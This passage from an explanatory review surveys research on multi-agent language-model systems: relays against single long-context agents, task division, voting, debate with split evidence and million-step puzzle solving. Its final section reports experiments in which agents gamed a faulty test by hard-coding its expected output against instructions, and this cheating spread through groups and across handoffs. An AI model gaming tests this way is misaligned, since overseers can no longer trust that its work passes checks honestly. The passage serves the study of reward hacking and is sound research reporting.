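To compare the costs, they measure the loss at each step as −log(chance of success), so that the losses of successive steps add up. Suppose this loss grows by λ for every token in view, each step adds *k* tokens, a handoff note has *s* tokens, and each handoff costs *h*. A relay that hands over after every step then beats the single agent once the number of steps exceeds

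2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*).

In their example, an agent works through a list of transactions with *k* = 400, *s* = 300, *h* = 0.02 and λ = 0.000005. The formula gives 21.5, so the single agent does better up to 21 transactions and the relay from 22. With these numbers, handing over after every four or five transactions would work better still, because the relay would need fewer notes. If length did no harm, λ would be zero and the relay would never do better than the single agent. Tran and Kiela describe this case when they assume perfect use of context, and their short questions probably come close to it.

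The experiment used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Each ledger starts at 50,000 and lists deposits, withdrawals and fees. Some entries refer to a transaction 3 to 12 steps earlier only by its number, so the agent has to remember the amount or find it in the notes. The single agent worked in one growing conversation. In the relay, each member handled five transactions and then wrote a note of about 300 tokens.

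The single agent got fewer than 3% of transactions wrong at the start of the conversation, but 71% once its context exceeded 36,000 tokens. For ledgers with 20 transactions, it reached the right final balance 49% of the time, compared with 64% for the relay. The figures were 4% and 18% for ledgers with 50 transactions, and 0% and 10% for those with 100.

The budgets were equal for each step but didn't include the relay's notes, so with 20 transactions the relay wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent. With 100, both wrote about 10,000, and the relay read only a tenth as much, because the single agent had to reread its whole conversation at every step. So at least on the longest ledgers, the relay of limited agents did better with fewer total tokens. Anchan and Sen predicted from separate measurements that the relay would start to beat the single agent at about ten transactions,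 but they tested no ledger shorter than 20, and nobody has yet seen the single agent win at this task.

The relay's success may have little to do with being a group. A single agent could write itself a note after every five transactions and clear everything else from its context. Anchan and Sen make this point about a similar case, calling the second agent incidental.

Recursive language models apply the same idea to very long documents. The document stays outside the model, which writes small programs to search it and passes excerpts to copies of itself. *Recursive Language Models* reports that this works for inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model can read at once. Together the copies handle a document that none of them sees whole, as Ought had wanted, and one copy at the top decides how to divide it.

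How well a task is divided can matter more than how many agents work on it. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included a task about investors whose transactions are buried in long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0% when copies voted on the answer. When an expert divided the task so that separate agents extracted and calculated each investor's figures, the score rose to 96.5% and the cost rose by 16%. Systems that devised their own division gained at most 6.6 percentage points, at roughly two to five times the cost of voting. Even a good division doesn't help if the agents get too many of the subtasks wrong, and the expert's division raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model, only from 22.1% to 22.6%.

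### More members or longer thinking?

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) ask whether a fixed budget for answering a yes-or-no question is better spent on more agents or on more thinking by one agent. They consider a hierarchy in which each manager hears from a few subordinates and passes on the majority view.

If a team has three members who are each right 51% of the time, independently of one another, its majority is right about 51.5% of the time. Tripling the number of members therefore raises the edge over a coin toss by half, from 1 to about 1.5 percentage points. If tripling a single agent's thinking would raise its edge by more than that proportion, it is better to let that agent think longer. Otherwise, it is better to add members.

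Misunderstandings make the hierarchy less attractive. If managers misread one message in six, the errors cancel the gain from voting, and adding levels achieves nothing. Von Neumann's faulty voting parts stopped being useful at the same threshold. Errors that members share reduce the gain further. Liu and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations with artificial agents, so it still lacks figures for how fast real models improve with more thinking, how often their messages are misread and how strongly members' errors are linked. Researchers could, in principle, measure all three.

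A group may also be worth its cost because it finishes sooner. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave groups of up to five agents sets of 20 small programming jobs. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, which says that if a share *p* of the work can be done at the same time, *n* workers can be at most

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as one. For five workers this comes to 3.6 if *p* is 90%, but only 1.2 if *p* is 20%. On the sets with the most independent jobs, the typical speed-up was about 2.2, and on those with the fewest it was close to nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the theoretical limit on the independent jobs, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of it. These tests measured time rather than the quality of answers on an equal budget.

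### Facts that members keep to themselves

In most of these experiments, every member could have read the whole problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested the harder case in which each member has only part of the evidence. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favoured the right one, but each member saw only two of them. The group could find the right candidate only if its members shared their evidence.

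The results were dismal:

| Arrangement | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy that sees everything, answering once | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate between copies that each see a part | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| 30 answers from copies that each see a part, then a vote | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate did much better than voting, but worse than picking a candidate at random, which would succeed 25% of the time. Debate also did worse than a sham debate in which members received messages about other questions (24.8%), although the sham debate used more tokens. A single agent with all the evidence did far better than the debaters and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

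The debaters failed because they shared little of their evidence. Every member mentioned all its private criteria in only 6% of questions. Most members favoured the wrong candidate from the start, and a member changed its mind only 4% of the time when four others agreed with it. A short trial with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model went no better. It got every question right when it saw all the evidence and none when the evidence was split. In that trial, 94% of its writing was reasoning that the other members couldn't see.

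Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and an instruction to list all private facts first might have helped a great deal. But the case matters for HCH, whose members always hold only part of the evidence. Two criteria fit in a few short sentences, so the team members had enough room to share them. They failed because they didn't identify which of their facts the others lacked.

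### A million steps without a mistake

The most impressive result for very small pieces of work came from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2^20 − 1 moves, just over a million. Leading models at the time could reliably solve it with five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

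Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to several fresh copies of a model, each given only the information needed for that move. Each copy's answer counted as a vote, and voting continued until one answer led every other by *k* votes. The system threw out answers with signs of trouble, such as a wrong format, because a copy that gets the format wrong has often reasoned badly too. The system made every move correctly, and small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

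The arithmetic explains why this is possible. Suppose a copy is right with probability *p* and all wrong copies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins the vote is

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If *p* is 99%, a lead of one vote gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer, and each extra vote in the lead multiplies those odds by 99. With *k* = 3, the odds are about 970,000 to 1. The group should then average about one mistake in a million moves, and has roughly a one in three chance of making none. With *k* = 4, the odds are 96 million to 1, and the chance of a perfect run is about 99%. Without voting, the first mistake would come after about 100 moves.

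The pieces have to be small to keep the amount of computation manageable. If each copy had to make 500 moves in a row, only about one attempt in 150 would be free of mistakes, and the group would need hundreds of long attempts before two agreed on the right answer. When each copy makes only one move, almost every vote is correct.

Meyerson and colleagues call this a "multi-agent advantage", because no single agent came close. But the setup favoured the group. People had divided the task into steps in advance, and the paper leaves open how a group could do this itself. Handoffs lost no information, because a list of which disk is on which peg fully describes the state of the puzzle. Any of these models could also have written a short program that prints all the moves. This takes a single agent one call, whereas the group needed millions. The experiment is therefore close to Turing's imaginary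 clerks, except that its agents were real and made mistakes.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a much shorter puzzle on which the same method fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of pieces have to change places on a single row by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, this takes 195 moves. The instructions gave OpenAI's o4-mini model the winning strategy, and it got most moves right almost every time. On a few moves it was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, and voting makes such errors more likely. If a copy is right 40% of the time, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning the vote when *k* is 3 and 4% when *k* is 8. In 50 attempts, the voting group never solved the puzzle.

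Pushkin and Abbé got much better results by letting members look slightly further ahead. Whenever the votes on a move differed, copies planned eight moves ahead instead of one, and the group combined plans that started from neighbouring positions. A bad move often leads to trouble a few moves later, so a copy that plans ahead has a chance to notice it. With this change the group solved 76% of the puzzles. Different models made mistakes on largely different moves, so a mixed group might also outvote the mistakes that copies of one model share, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't try this.

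### A discussion inside one model

The line between a group and a single agent is less clear for language models than for people. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) looked at the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before answering. These often read like a conversation in which one voice raises a question, another objects and a third tries to reconcile them. Models rewarded only for correct answers began to reason this way more often, which suggests that it helps them answer correctly.

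If so, a single agent already gets some of the benefits of debate. It also needs no handoffs, because each "voice" can read everything the others have written. This could be one reason why Tran and Kiela found so little advantage in separate debaters, although their experiments weren't designed to test it. The result would fit Minsky's view of the mind, since it makes one thinker look like an organisation. It would also weaken the case that a group of separate agents will find something that a single agent with the same budget can't.

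### Cheating that spreads

Team members that read each other's work can also adopt each other's mistakes. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro debates, all five members agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with only 2.4% when five copies answered without communicating.

The same thing can happen to honesty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments run in November with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. An agent could pass only by writing code to produce the faulty test's expected answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could hand in a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test.

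OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Vaid then let agents see a record of what others in their group had submitted. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

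Vaid suggests two explanations, and both could be right. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. The cheat also shows them a method that works, while every honest attempt in the record has failed. With no example in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that code which passes the tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. So some of what looks like social influence may come from the wording of the instructions.

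Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% after the first round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share of cheaters stayed at 12%.

This is the first good measurement of what Wentworth feared about HCH, that messages spread because members like to repeat them rather than because they are right. It also undermines the hope that a group will behave well if each member behaves well alone. But the effect isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were of one kind, and Vaid supplied the first cheat in most experiments,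 so it is unknown how often cheating spreads in ordinary use.

Vaid also tested whether the habit of cheating survives a handoff. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat got a second problem with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure fell to 39%. Passing on only written notes loses half-formed ideas in a relay, and here it also removed most of the habit.
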